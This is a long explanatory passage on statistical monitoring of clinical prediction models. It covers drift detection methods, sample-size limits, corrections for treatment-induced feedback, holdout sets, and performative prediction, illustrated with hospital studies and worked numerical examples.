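If the model catches only 73 of the 100 patients who deteriorate in a month, its sensitivity appears to have fallen from 80%. To see whether chance could explain the fall, the hospital can calculate how much the monthly figure varies when nothing has changed. For a true sensitivity p and n patients with the outcome, about 95% of results lie within this distance of p:

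1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n)

With p = 0.8 and n = 100, the distance is 0.078, or about 8 percentage points. A model with an unchanged sensitivity of 80% will usually give monthly figures from 72% to 88%, so a result of 73% is unremarkable. With 400 events the distance is about 4 points, because halving it takes four times as many events.

Only patients who deteriorate count towards sensitivity, so the total number of patients can be misleading. The same month includes 1,900 patients who did not deteriorate, which is enough to estimate a specificity of 90% to within 1.4 percentage points. Overall calibration is less certain. If the model predicts 100 cases, chance alone will move the ratio of observed to predicted cases by up to about 0.19 in either direction in most months. The hospital would notice within a month if risk halved, but not if it fell by a tenth.

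A smaller group of patients takes much longer to assess. A group that makes up a tenth of admissions and deteriorates at the same rate as other patients has ten events a month. The hospital needs ten months to collect 100 events from this group and more than three years to collect 400.

These figures describe the precision of an estimate, and detecting a decline reliably takes even more data. The hospital needs about 140 events for an 80% chance of detecting a fall in sensitivity from 80% to 70% with a conventional test at the 5% level. It needs about 530 events to detect a fall to 75%, and collecting them takes over five months for the whole hospital and more than four years for the smaller group. These times assume that the hospital knows the baseline exactly and learns outcomes immediately. A monthly report that shows no problem in a small group is therefore weak evidence that the model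 works well for that group.

### Control charts and cumulative sums

Factories have faced a similar problem for about a century, because a machine's output varies a little even when it is working properly. Feng, Phillips and colleagues (2022), in *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement*, recommend adapting factory methods to clinical models. They distinguish common-cause variation, the predictable scatter of a stable system, from special-cause variation, which comes from an unexpected change. A control chart plots a measure over time with limits around its normal range, and a point outside the limits suggests a special cause.

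The simplest chart uses limits three standard deviations from the baseline. In the example, the baseline is 20 missed patients out of the 100 who deteriorate each month, with a standard deviation of 4, so the upper limit is 32. SigmaXL's *Average Run Length (ARL)*, a guide from a statistics software company, says that a chart with both an upper and a lower limit gives a false alarm about once in 370 points when nothing has changed. With only an upper limit, the average gap between false alarms doubles to about 740 points.

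This chart works well for a sudden breakdown but poorly for a modest, lasting decline. Suppose sensitivity falls to 76%, so that the model misses 24 patients in an average month, one standard deviation more than before. Each month then has only about a 2.3% chance of going above 32, so the average wait for an alarm is about 44 months. The chart uses only one month's count at a time, so ten slightly bad months in a row do not trigger an alarm unless one of them goes above 32.

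A cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, adds the months together. For each month t, the hospital first calculates z(t), the number of standard deviations by which the misses exceed the baseline. With 24 misses, z is (24 − 20) / 4 = 1. It then updates a running total:

S(t) = max(0, S(t−1) + z(t) − k)

Subtracting the allowance k, here 0.5, every month keeps ordinary scatter from building up. The maximum keeps the total from going below zero, so a long good spell cannot delay the response to a later decline. An alarm occurs when S exceeds a limit, here 4. In the table, the sensitivity falls after the second month.

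| Month | Missed patients | z | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 2 | 17 | −0.75 | 0 |
| 3 | 22 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 4 | 25 | 1.25 | 0.75 |
| 5 | 23 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| 6 | 27 | 1.75 | 2.25 |
| 7 | 21 | 0.25 | 2.00 |
| 8 | 26 | 1.50 | 3.00 |
| 9 | 24 | 1.00 | 3.50 |
| 10 | 26 | 1.50 | 4.50 (alarm) |

The CUSUM gives an alarm in the eighth month of the decline, although no month came close to 32 misses. With these settings, a CUSUM takes about 8 periods on average to detect a lasting rise of one standard deviation, compared with 44 for the three-sigma rule.

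The CUSUM is faster partly because it gives more false alarms. With a limit of 4, it gives one about every 340 periods, compared with every 740 for the simple chart. Raising the limit to 5 reduces this to about one every 930 periods, and the average delay of 10.38 periods (SigmaXL) is still less than a quarter of the simple chart's 44. Bourazas (2026), in the university slides *Statistical Process Control*, explains that k is 0.5 because setting k to half the shift one wants to detect gives the shortest delay for that shift among all charts with the same false-alarm rate. A hospital worried only about large, sudden failures would choose a larger k.

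The length of a period also affects how often false alarms occur. One false alarm in 340 periods means one every 28 years on a monthly chart but about one a year on a daily chart. A hospital with twenty daily charts would investigate a false alarm every two or three weeks.

The calculations also depend on an accurate baseline. Suppose the true sensitivity was always 78% but the hospital recorded 80%, an error that chance could easily produce with 100 events. Monthly misses would then exceed the recorded baseline by half a standard deviation on average, and the chart would give an alarm about every 27 months even though the model had not changed. Seasonal illness has a similar effect. Feng and colleagues suggest calculating an expected value for each period from known causes such as the season, and charting how far the observed value differs from it.

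Feng's team demonstrates the method on a hypothetical system that predicts a patient's blood pressure 15 minutes ahead. The simulation adds one patient at each time point. At point 30, it slightly shifts the patients' initial blood pressure and makes a larger change in how the inputs relate to the later pressure. A CUSUM of the prediction errors crosses its limit at point 35, five patients later. A hospital cannot use this delay to estimate how soon it would detect real drift in a model of death or readmission, because the delay comes from a single simulated run with a change the researchers introduced, and because blood pressure, unlike those outcomes, is known within minutes.

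### A window that adjusts its length

A team that calculates calibration over the latest month or quarter must choose between a short window, which contains few outcomes, and a long one, which mixes current patients with earlier ones. Adaptive windowing (ADWIN) sets the window's length based on the data. It needs one number for each patient whose outcome is known. For calibration, this can be the gap between the patient's predicted risk and the observed rate among recent patients with similar predictions.

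1. Add the newest error to the window.
2. Split the window at every possible point and compare the average error in the older part with the average in the newer part.
3. If the averages differ by more than a limit at any split, report a change and delete the older part.
4. Otherwise keep the whole window, which grows by one patient.

In the basic version, the limit for a split into n₀ older and n₁ newer patients is √(ln(4n/δ) / (2m)), where n is the total number of patients, δ is the accepted probability of a false alarm and 1/m = 1/n₀ + 1/n₁. For 1,000 patients on each side and a δ of 5%, the limit is 0.11, or 11 percentage points, which is far too coarse for a model whose average prediction is 5%. A refined version accounts for how much the errors vary. If their standard deviation is 2 points, the limit drops to about 2 points.

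After an alarm, the patients left in the adaptive window show roughly when the change happened, and their data can be used to recalibrate the model. Dolin and colleagues consider adaptive windows well suited to slow changes that comparing two fixed periods could miss. But the method needs patient outcomes, so it cannot raise an alarm until those are available.

### Comparing patients without waiting for outcomes

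A two-sample test checks whether two sets of data could plausibly come from the same distribution. A hospital can use one to compare a month's inputs with those of the baseline period as soon as the month ends. For a single input, such as a blood result, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test measures the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions. Testing each input separately can miss a change in how the inputs relate to each other, for example if high heart rates used to occur mostly with fever and now occur mostly without it.

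Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares all inputs at once. It uses a kernel, a function that gives a pair of patients a similarity score close to 1 if their data are nearly the same and close to 0 if they are very different. The squared discrepancy is:

MMD² = (average similarity of two baseline patients) + (average similarity of two recent patients) − 2 × (average similarity of a baseline patient and a recent one)

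If the groups have the same distribution, patients from different groups are as similar on average as patients from the same group, and the discrepancy is about zero. To judge whether a larger discrepancy could be due to chance, an analyst pools the patients, divides them into two groups at random and recalculates the discrepancy, perhaps a thousand times. If fewer than 5% of the random divisions give a discrepancy at least as large as the original, the shift is statistically significant at the 5% level.

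With dozens of inputs, most pairs of patients are dissimilar in some way, and the test needs large samples. Analysts therefore often reduce each patient's data to a few numbers first. Black box shift estimation uses the model's own outputs for this purpose, without needing to know how the model works inside. In its original form it also estimates how common the outcome has become. Take the earlier sepsis model, which sent alerts for 60% of patients with sepsis and 15.6% of those without. If π is the share of patients with sepsis, then:

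alert rate = 0.6 × π + 0.156 × (1 − π)

When the sepsis rate is 10%, the model sends alerts for 20% of patients. If the alert rate rises to 24.4%, the equation gives a sepsis rate of 20%, and the hospital needs no labels to calculate it. This estimate is correct only under pure label shift. A new thermometer that reads too high could cause the same rise in alerts with no additional sepsis.

Comparing inputs and outputs also misses changes in risk that affect neither. In the earlier example, infection control halved the sepsis risk but left the model's inputs and outputs unchanged, so no such test could have detected the problem, however large the sample.

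### The cost of many tests

A monitoring plan can easily include 20 tests a month, for example on 15 inputs, the alert rate and four measures of performance. If each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a month without drift is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. Over a year without drift, the team should expect about 12 false alarms.

A simple remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% among the tests. Each test then has a significance level of 0.25%, and the chance of any false alarm in a month stays just under 5%. The correction also makes each test less sensitive to real changes. To keep an 80% chance of detecting a given change, each test needs nearly twice as many patients or events. It therefore makes sense to run fewer tests and give more attention to the inputs the model relies on most.

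Other methods control the false discovery rate, the expected share of alarms that are false. Dolin and colleagues mention SAFFRON, which handles tests that arrive one after another, and e-BH, which remains valid when measures are correlated. These methods suit a hospital that can tolerate an occasional wasted investigation as long as most investigations find a real problem.

### Testing as the outcomes arrive

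Dolin's team argues that monitoring of clinical models should be statistically valid, meaning that its error rates follow from stated assumptions. They write that clinicians now tend to check average performance by hand and at irregular times, so a decline may do considerable harm before anyone confirms it. They propose formally testing whether the data have changed and whether performance has fallen by more than an agreed margin. If the baseline sensitivity is 80% and the margin is 5 points, an alarm requires good evidence that the true sensitivity is below 75%. A trivial loss therefore cannot trigger an alarm just because the hospital has a lot of data.

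The proposed test assumes that performance is acceptable and raises an alarm only if the data contradict this. Dolin and colleagues describe it as useful for demonstrating sustained performance, but with few labels it will usually raise no alarm whether or not the model is sound. To demonstrate that a model still works, a hospital would have to assume instead that the loss exceeds the margin, and collect enough outcomes to rule that out.

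Repeated testing raises a further difficulty. A hospital that tests each month's data at the 5% level has a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year, even with a single measure. Sequential tests solve this by allowing a look after every patient. One version keeps an e-value, a running measure of the evidence for a decline, which starts at 1. To look for a fall in sensitivity from 80% to 70%, the hospital updates it whenever a patient deteriorates:

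- If the model missed the patient, multiply by 0.30 / 0.20 = 1.5.
- If the model caught the patient, multiply by 0.70 / 0.80 = 0.875.

If the sensitivity is still 80%, the average multiplier is 0.2 × 1.5 + 0.8 × 0.875 = 1, so the e-value has no tendency to grow. Ville's inequality then limits the chance that it ever reaches 20, and so gives a false alarm, to at most 5%, even if the hospital checks it every day for ten years and stops whenever it likes. An ordinary CUSUM has no such guarantee and will eventually give a false alarm. However, a CUSUM cannot fall below zero, while an e-value can fall far below 1 during good years and then take a long time to recover when the model declines.

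Sequential testing lets the hospital stop early when the evidence is strong, but it still needs labels, meaning recorded outcomes. If the sensitivity really has fallen to 70%, the e-value takes an average of about 110 events to reach 20. That is roughly one month for the whole hospital and eleven months for a group that makes up a tenth of it. A version designed to detect a fall to 75% needs more than 400 events.

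Dolin and colleagues suggest that a hospital can use fewer labels by reviewing the records of patients whose outcomes would be most informative, or by substituting an earlier outcome, such as readmission within 30 days instead of 90. But if reviewers look mainly at uncertain predictions, the analysis has to correct for this selection, and the relationship between the early and late outcomes can change. The tests also assume that patients within each period are independent, which is doubtful during an outbreak or when the same person is admitted repeatedly.

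### Detection and retraining in seven Toronto hospitals

In *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025) tested label-free detection of data shifts on hospital records and used it to decide when to retrain a model. The records covered 143,049 patients who stayed on general medical wards in seven Toronto hospitals between January 2010 and August 2020. The model, a neural network for data recorded over time, predicted every 24 hours whether a patient would die in hospital within two weeks. It used 91 inputs, including laboratory tests, transfusions and imaging reports. The researchers trained it on data up to 2018 and simulated its use in 2019 and 2020.

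To choose a detector, the researchers made artificial changes to the data and compared several methods. The best combination reduced each patient's record to the outputs of a classifier, as in black box shift estimation, and used maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) to compare the outputs. When they applied it to real changes, it found shifts between age groups and between patients from different places, such as nursing homes, but not between men and women. Moving a model from the community hospitals to the academic hospitals produced a shift, but the reverse did not. Among patients aged 65 or over, the move to the academic hospitals lowered the AUC by 0.05.

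Two of the laboratory changes at one hospital also produced shifts. Doctors there changed how often they ordered two blood tests: D-dimer, which helps to rule out clots, and BNP, a marker of heart failure. Among patients with respiratory disease, the AUC fell by 0.12. (The paper is inconsistent about which change came in 2015 and which came later.) A switch to high-sensitivity troponin at two other hospitals produced no detectable shift, though the troponin values may still have changed. The detector compared the outputs of a model that predicts death, so it would hardly register a change in an input that had little influence on them.

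The choice of window affected whether the researchers detected a shift during COVID-19. They found none when they treated the pandemic as a single period, but with a 14-day window moved forward daily, they found shifts in April 2020, during the first wave and Ontario's lockdown. Daily testing also produces false alarms. At the 1% level the team eventually preferred, a test on each of the roughly 550 days from March 2019 to August 2020 would flag five or six days even without drift.

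The researchers compared leaving the model unchanged with updating it at fixed intervals or whenever the detector found a shift. Updating after a detected shift gave better results than updating at fixed intervals. The best settings were an update interval of 120 days, the latest 60 days of data and a detection test on 1,000 hospital stays. Training for longer led to overfitting and to "catastrophic forgetting", in which a model loses what it learned from older data. Retraining on data from all recent patients worked better than using only those whose outcomes the model had predicted correctly.

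The paper reports that shift-triggered updating raised the AUC by 0.44 (standard deviation 0.02) over the locked model during the pandemic. This figure is inconsistent with the study's other results. An AUC cannot exceed 1, so a gain of 0.44 would mean that the locked model had an AUC of at most 0.56, barely better than guessing. Yet the paper gives the original model AUCs between 0.75 and 0.87 for the main diagnostic groups in the 2019–2020 test data. The improvements from training on several hospitals were only 0.04 to 0.05. A misplaced decimal point, with 0.04 or 0.044 intended, would fit these numbers, but that is a guess, and no published correction has been found.

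The direction of the result is more credible than its size, but an interval of 120 days allows only four or five updates in 18 months. The team also seems to have chosen the settings using the same 18 months of data in which it measured the benefit, which tends to make a method look better than it will in future. The standard errors come from five training runs with different random starting values, so they leave out the uncertainty from the limited number of patients, which is likely to be large for the smaller diagnostic groups. A hospital could reasonably use the detector as a prompt for investigation, but the evidence is too weak to justify letting it retrain a model automatically.

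Detecting drift in the study did not require labels, but retraining did, because a model can learn new risks only from patients whose outcomes are known. A sudden change may therefore trigger an alarm weeks before there is enough suitable data to update the model.

### Early signals and late outcomes

Label-free and outcome-based monitoring can disagree. *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* (Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues, 2024) examined 239,235 chest X-rays from a three-site hospital system in Mississauga, near Toronto, taken before and after COVID-19 arrived. The average AUC of a model that checked the images for 14 findings hardly changed during the first wave, but a label-free test that combined image features with the model's outputs detected a shift, though with a delay.

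The model was still ranking patients as well as before, but Kore and colleagues see the alarm as a reason to monitor the data as well as performance, since a stable average can miss changes that matter. An AUC for 14 established findings is a poor guide to how the model handles X-rays of people with a new disease. Averages can also hide losses. When the researchers artificially changed the mix of patients, performance on individual findings changed more than the overall AUC. The alarm in the first wave was therefore a good reason to re-examine the model, but not evidence that it had become less accurate.

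Label-free tests are also slower than they first appear, because they can need large samples. When the team raised the proportion of men in another experiment, samples of 500 images never produced a significant result, while samples of 4,000 did once the increase reached 40%. A large radiology provider takes 4,000 chest X-rays in days, but a small one needs months, and by then some outcomes would be available anyway. The test also detected a 5% increase in patients aged 18 to 35 but needed a 30% increase in those aged 65 or over, and the researchers could not fully explain the difference.

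An alarm can correctly detect a change in the data without identifying its cause. *From Tea Leaves to System Maps* (Leest, Raibulet and colleagues, 2025), a review of 94 studies of monitoring in many industries, gives the example of a website where visits from young users suddenly drop. If the cause is a temporary advertising campaign aimed at older shoppers, the drop is harmless. If a competitor's sale has changed young people's behaviour, the model might need retraining, and if the data feed is faulty, the feed needs repair. The statistical test gives the same result in all three cases. In a hospital, a drop in the number of blood tests could likewise reflect a holiday, a new ordering policy or a broken link to the laboratory. If the link is broken, retraining the model on the incomplete data would build the fault into it.

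Outcome-based measures are more relevant because they concern the predictions themselves, but a model of one-year risk can harm patients for a year before these measures reveal a problem. Outcomes can also mislead when staff prevent the events that the model predicted. Feng and colleagues suggest monitoring a surrogate outcome that arrives sooner. For example, a hospital can check how well a model of 30-day survival ranks patients by survival to five days. The surrogate does not have to meet the standards of a drug trial, because a false alarm leads only to an investigation. However, it can miss a change that affects only later deaths.

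Little is known about how often any of these signals leads to a useful intervention. Of the 39 publications that Andersen and colleagues reviewed, only 9 reported that anyone had tested or used the method in clinical practice, and a third were simulations. They describe the relationship between label-free signals and actual performance as highly unpredictable, so a change in a label-free signal warrants a different response from a change in measured performance.

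When a label-free test raises an alarm, the hospital can check within a day whether the data feeds are working and ask the laboratory, the wards and the software supplier what has changed. Staff can repair any fault they find without waiting for outcomes. If they find none, clinicians can review a random sample of recent patients to get the first labels in days instead of months. At a 5% event rate, a sample of 200 patients contains about ten who deteriorated, which is enough to show that the model now misses most of them but not enough to detect a drop in sensitivity from 80% to 70%.

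## Monitoring a model that changes the outcomes it predicts

Comparing predictions with outcomes is a fair test only if the predictions did not affect the outcomes. When staff act on an alert and prevent the event, the record shows an alert with no event, as it would after a false alarm. A treatment that is prompted by a prediction and prevents the predicted outcome is called a confounding medical intervention. Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2023), in *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops*, prefer the term "interfering medical interventions" because, strictly speaking, the predictions do not confound the relationship between treatment and outcome.

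### How a prevented event becomes a false alarm

Suppose a model covers 1,000 patients and raises alerts for 200 of them. Without treatment, 70 of those 200 would deteriorate, and so would 30 of the other 800. Staff treat all 200, and the treatment prevents 35 of the 70 from deteriorating.

| Group | Patients | Events without treatment | Events recorded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 200 | 70 | 35 |
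| No alert | 800 | 30 | 30 |
| All | 1,000 | 100 | 65 |

Without treatment, the positive predictive value would be 35% (70 out of 200) and the sensitivity 70% (70 out of 100). From its records, the hospital instead calculates a predictive value of 17.5% (35 out of 200) and a sensitivity of 54% (35 out of 65). If the predicted risks added up to 100 events, the ratio of observed to expected events would be 0.65, so the model would also appear poorly calibrated, with predicted risks that are too high. These measures are lower because treatment prompted by the alerts prevented events in 35 people, not because the model changed.

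A model's measured performance gets worse as the treatment gets better and as staff respond to more of the alerts. In *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026) added simulated treatments to the results of a published hospital model with a true AUC of 0.86. As the treatments became more frequent and more effective, the apparent AUC fell as low as 0.24, far worse than guessing, because the treatments prevented events among high-scoring patients but not among low-scoring ones. Real treatments rarely work so well, but a much smaller drop could lead a hospital to withdraw a useful model.

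### Correcting the figures

Ansari and colleagues propose a correction that adds the prevented events back. In their notation, D is the event, A is an alert, and CE(M) is the model's causal effect on the event rate, which is the rate with the model in use minus the rate the same patients would have had without it. In the example, CE(M) is 6.5% − 10%, or −0.035.

True positive predictive value = P(D | A) − CE(M) / P(A)
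= 0.175 + 0.035 / 0.2 = 0.35

True sensitivity = 1 − P(D | no A) × P(no A) / (P(D) − CE(M))
= 1 − 0.0375 × 0.8 / (0.065 + 0.035) = 0.70

The negative predictive value, the share of patients without an alert who stay well, needs no correction if the model affects care only through its alerts. A hospital that cannot estimate CE(M) can therefore still track the event rate among patients without alerts, here 3.75%. A rise would be worth investigating, although it could mean that patients have become sicker rather than that the model has become less accurate.

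The difficulty is that nobody observes the 10% event rate that would have occurred without the model. The hospital could take it from old records, but only by assuming that nothing else has changed since then, which is rarely true. Ansari's team instead calculates CE(M) from the effect of the treatment:

CE(M) = (average effect on patients treated after release × share treated after release) − (average effect on patients treated before release × share treated before release)

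In the example, treatment lowers treated patients' risk by 17.5 percentage points and the hospital treats 20% of its patients, which gives −0.175 × 0.2 = −0.035. Nobody received the treatment before release, so the second term is zero. If some patients had already received it, the corrected figures would measure the model's performance under the earlier pattern of care.

The method needs a good estimate of the treatment's effect, which is hard to get from routine records. Doctors tend to treat the patients who look sickest, so a simple comparison with untreated patients makes the treatment seem weaker than it is. Analysts have to adjust for everything that influenced both the decision to treat and the outcome, and no test can confirm that they have. If the hospital estimated that treatment lowered risk by 12.5 percentage points instead of 17.5, the corrected predictive value would be 30%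 instead of 35%. The error is smaller when the model prompts few extra treatments. For example, in an intensive care unit that is always full, a model changes which patients get a bed but has little effect on the number treated there.

The correction also assumes that the model influences care only through its alerts. This assumption fails if a nurse sees the underlying score or checks a patient less often because no alert has sounded. The method covers only yes-or-no outcomes and a single prediction per patient or hospital stay, so it would not suit a sepsis model that updates its risk estimate every hour.

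So far the evidence for the correction comes from simulations of a million patients and 100 clinicians. When the model raised the probability of treatment by 16 percentage points, the recorded sensitivity was off by about 40% of its true value and the recorded predictive value by about 65%. The corrected figures stayed close to the true values in all four scenarios, but in every one the simulated clinicians gave no weight to information that only they had. Real clinicians notice things that may never reach the database, such as a patient's colour or confusion, and this kind of confounding is the most likely to bias an estimate. The simulations support the algebra but do not show that a hospital can estimate CE(M) well enough to use it. Until someone tests that, a hospital would do better to report corrected figures for a range of plausible treatment effects than for a single one.

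### Withholding alerts, tracking outcomes and adjusting for treatment

A hospital can avoid estimating the treatment's effect by hiding the model's output for a few randomly chosen patients and measuring the model's performance only among them. Doctors still treat these patients, but without seeing its output. Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues (2022), in *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating*, call such a group a holdout set and propose it mainly as a source of data for retraining. They warn that patients who had a score but went untreated are not a substitute. Those patients are likely to differ from the rest, because doctors probably had reasons not to treat them.

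Holdout sets provide information slowly. In the hospital from the previous section, which has 100 events a month, withholding alerts from 5% of patients would yield about five usable events a month. Collecting the 140 events needed to detect a fall in sensitivity from 80% to 70% would take more than two years. Staff may also learn which patients set off alerts and start treating similar patients in the holdout set the same way.

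A larger holdout set, the group whose care the model does not guide, gives better data but denies more people the model's benefit. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues used two methods to calculate the best size of this set for a model of pre-eclampsia, a dangerous rise in blood pressure during pregnancy that aspirin can help prevent. For about 400,000 pregnancies over five years, one method gave 10,271 women, or about 2.6%, and the other gave 13,313, with almost the same expected number of cases. Both calculations combined published figures with synthetic data, so they illustrate the methods and are not a recommendation for real clinics.

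The ethical objection to hold-out sets is that a doctor with access to an accurate risk score has a duty to consider it. Chislett, Aslett and colleagues (2024), in *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management*, point out that randomising patients in a drug trial is justified by uncertainty about which treatment is better. Once a hospital knows that a model helps patients, that uncertainty is gone, and if the model does not help, there is no reason to keep it. Asking for volunteers respects patients' choices, but volunteers differ from other patients, which biases the results. Randomising whole hospitals or regions gives everyone in one place the same care, but makes care depend on where people live.

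Chislett's team concludes that whether a holdout set is ethical depends on the outcome being predicted. In Scotland, a model called SPARRA gives family doctors a monthly estimate of each patient's risk of an emergency admission within a year. Doctors consider the score alongside many other factors, and harm from its absence would probably be small and slow, so a case can be made for a holdout set. The Epic Sepsis Model updates its predictions every 15 minutes for people already in hospital, and the team calls a holdout set for it a "gross violation" of research ethics, with or without consent. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues reply to such concerns that a holdout set limits the harm from poor predictions to a few people, whereas an inaccurate update affects everyone. That argument is persuasive for SPARRA, but it does not justify withholding a sepsis warning from a patient who may die within hours.

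Another option is to track patients' outcomes, such as deaths or transfers to intensive care, instead of the model's accuracy. These are the results that matter to patients, but they are not enough to determine whether the model is at fault. As Ansari and colleagues note, clinicians may ignore the alerts or have no effective treatment to offer. Outcomes can also improve for unrelated reasons, such as the end of the flu season. A trial that gives only some randomly chosen clinicians access to the model would separate its effect from these changes, but some patients would be treated without the model's output.

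Hospitals can also adjust for treatment statistically. A simple way is to add treatment to the model's inputs, but this can make its predictions worse. Sicker people are more likely to receive treatment, so the model may associate treatment with higher risk and raise its prediction for patients whose risk has fallen. The adjustment also needs records of who was treated and why. Chislett and colleagues say that such records are often impractical to collect in Britain, and that staff can rarely say how much a score influenced a decision.

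Feng and colleagues weight patients instead. If patients of a certain kind had a 20% chance of going untreated, each untreated patient counts five times, to stand in for the four who were treated. This works only if every kind of patient has some chance of being treated and some chance of not being treated, and if the records contain everything that affected both the treatment decision and the outcome. As clinicians follow a model more closely, fewer high-risk patients go untreated and the weights become unreliable.

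The team compared several ways to monitor a simulated model of hospital readmission, where clinicians could book a follow-up appointment within five days. Monitoring without any adjustment raised the alarm fastest when risk changed for all patients, partly because the predictive value had already dropped when the model went into use, but it was among the slowest methods in some other cases. Randomising the appointments sped up detection when the change affected patients with follow-up and slowed it when the change affected those without. The most sensitive of the adjusted methods tested whether predictions were too extreme in any group of patients. It needs no weights, so a hospital could use it without randomising anyone, but it depends on complete records of what influenced treatment.

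### When a prediction brings about a bad outcome

A harmful model can also look accurate. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical clinic that gives radiotherapy to everyone with end-stage cancer. To reduce overtreatment, the clinic adopts a model that predicts six-month survival from tumour growth rate, and starts treating only patients with a good predicted outlook, whose tumours grow slowly. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the clinic withholds treatment from the patients it would help most.

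A hypothetical example shows why the AUC does not reveal the mistake. Suppose each group has 100 patients. With radiotherapy, 60 patients with slow-growing tumours and 40 with fast-growing tumours survive six months. Without it, only 20 of those with fast-growing tumours survive that long. The new policy causes 20 more deaths within six months, yet the model's AUC rises from 0.60 to 0.71 because the two groups' survival rates now differ more.

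Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove when a model can harm patients without its AUC falling in a simple setting. A single yes-or-no feature divides patients into two groups, and the mix of patients stays the same. Before the model was introduced, staff treated either everyone or no one; the model leads them to treat only one group. Under these conditions, the AUC cannot fall if treatment benefits both groups and staff reserve it for the group with the better outlook. The new policy is harmful if it withdraws treatment that was helping a group or introduces treatment that hurts one. Neither result depends on the model's accuracy before release.

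When the conditions hold, a hospital can tell benefit from harm by combining the change in AUC with its earlier policy:

| Whom staff treat with the model | Whom they treated before | If the AUC rises | If the AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with a good outlook | Everyone | Harm | Benefit |
| Patients with a good outlook | No one | Benefit | Harm |
| Patients with a poor outlook | Everyone | Benefit | Harm |
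| Patients with a poor outlook | No one | Harm | Benefit |

The alert example belongs in the last row of the table, where the drop in AUC was a sign of success. Most hospitals treated some patients before they had a model, so they cannot read the answer directly from the table. Van Amsterdam's team recommends the table only for judging a model already released without a proper trial.

They also prove that a model that is well calibrated both before and after release is useless for treatment decisions. If 35% of patients with alerts still deteriorated after treatment, the treatment would have achieved nothing. The proof assumes that nothing else changes, so in practice an unrelated rise in risk could hide a real benefit. Even so, unchanged calibration is the wrong thing for a hospital to require of a model meant to prevent events.

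Care after cardiac arrest provides evidence of the danger, although it concerns doctors' judgements more than models. *Recovery Potential in Patients After Cardiac Arrest* followed 2,391 people who were in a coma after resuscitation, of whom 1,431 died after doctors limited or withdrew life support. Independent experts judged that 913 of those who died had some chance of recovery. Nobody can check these judgements, and some of the chances may have been slim. A model trained on such records would learn from all 1,431 deaths as if recovery had been impossible. To avoid this problem, *Neuroprognostication after cardiac arrest in patients without withdrawal of life-sustaining therapy* (Goetze, Rémi and colleagues, 2026) studied only patients whose life support continued.

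### Retraining on altered outcomes

Researchers call a prediction performative when it influences the outcome it forecasts. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) describes a cycle in which developers fit a model, its use changes the data, and they fit the next version to the changed data.

In the alert example, suppose the original model gave all 200 patients with alerts a risk of 35%, and the hospital's threshold is 20%. After treatment, only 17.5% of them have a recorded event, so a retrained model gives similar patients a risk of 17.5% and raises no alert. Staff stop treating such patients, 70 of the next 200 deteriorate, and the next retraining restores the alerts. The hospital would alternate between preventing 35 events and preventing none.

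In the radiotherapy example, retraining makes the mistake permanent. Recorded survival with a fast-growing tumour has dropped from 40% to 20%, so the new version predicts 20%. The clinic keeps withholding treatment from these patients, and 20% of them survive. The model is now perfectly calibrated, and nothing in the new data would lead the clinic to reconsider.

One model can also distort the data used to train another. If alerts for kidney injury save lives, a model of hospital deaths trained on the same patients will underestimate how dangerous kidney injury is without prompt treatment. Mount Sinai's *What Is the Impact of Predictive AI in the Health Care Setting?* quotes the lead researcher of a simulation study advising health systems to track which patients the predictions affected. Without such a record, nobody can later tell which outcomes a model may have altered.

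### Stable and optimal models

A model is performatively stable if retraining it on the data produced by its own use gives the same model again. It is performatively optimal if no other model would have a lower error once in use. Fybish and Susnjak (2025), in *When Predictions Shape Reality*, give the usual formula for that error, called the performative risk:

PR(θ) = the average of ℓ(z; θ) over data z drawn from D(θ)

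Here θ stands for the model's parameters, ℓ for its error on one case, and D(θ) for the data that arise when that model is in use. A stable model has the lowest error of any model on the data its own use produces, but using another model might produce data that are easier to predict. An optimal model has the lowest error when each model is judged on the data its own use produces.

Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues illustrate stability with a patient whose risk of heart disease is 50% without treatment and 10% with it. To make the calculation exact, suppose the chance of treatment equals the predicted risk r. The actual risk is then 50% − 0.4r. If the first model predicts 50%, retraining gives 30%, then 38%, then 34.8%, and eventually settles at the stable prediction of about 35.7%. The optimal prediction, which minimizes expected squared error, is about 38.9%. It overstates the actual risk of 34.4%,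 but its error is lower because it leads to more treatment, which makes heart disease rarer and so easier to predict.

A doctor deciding whether to treat this patient needs to know the 50% risk without treatment, which neither model gives. Minimising error can even favour a harmful model. If a prediction of certain death always led doctors to withdraw life support, and the patient always died as a result, the prediction would have no error.

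Earlier proofs that retraining settles down required the model to have only a weak influence on the data. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, shows that it can also settle when the influence is strong, provided that part of the outcome does not depend on the model. In the basic case, each retraining follows this rule:

new prediction = (s + β × old prediction) / (1 + δ)

The stable signal s is the part of the outcome that does not depend on the model, β measures the model's influence, and δ is a penalty on large predictions. The predictions converge if the size of β is less than 1 + δ, so a large enough penalty makes them converge however strong the feedback is. In the heart example, s is 50%, β is −0.4 and no penalty is needed.

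Retraining recovers the stable signal only up to a scaling factor. Hardt concludes that it preserves the ranking but not the absolute numbers. A ranking is enough for ordering videos on a website, but treating everyone above a 20% risk requires accurate absolute numbers. The ranking can also be wrong if the model's influence differs between people, as it will when a treatment helps some more than others. For example, if a second patient's risk is 45% with or without treatment, retraining leaves that prediction at 45%. This ranks the second patient above the first, whose prediction is 35.7%, even though the first was at greater risk without treatment and could have benefited from it.

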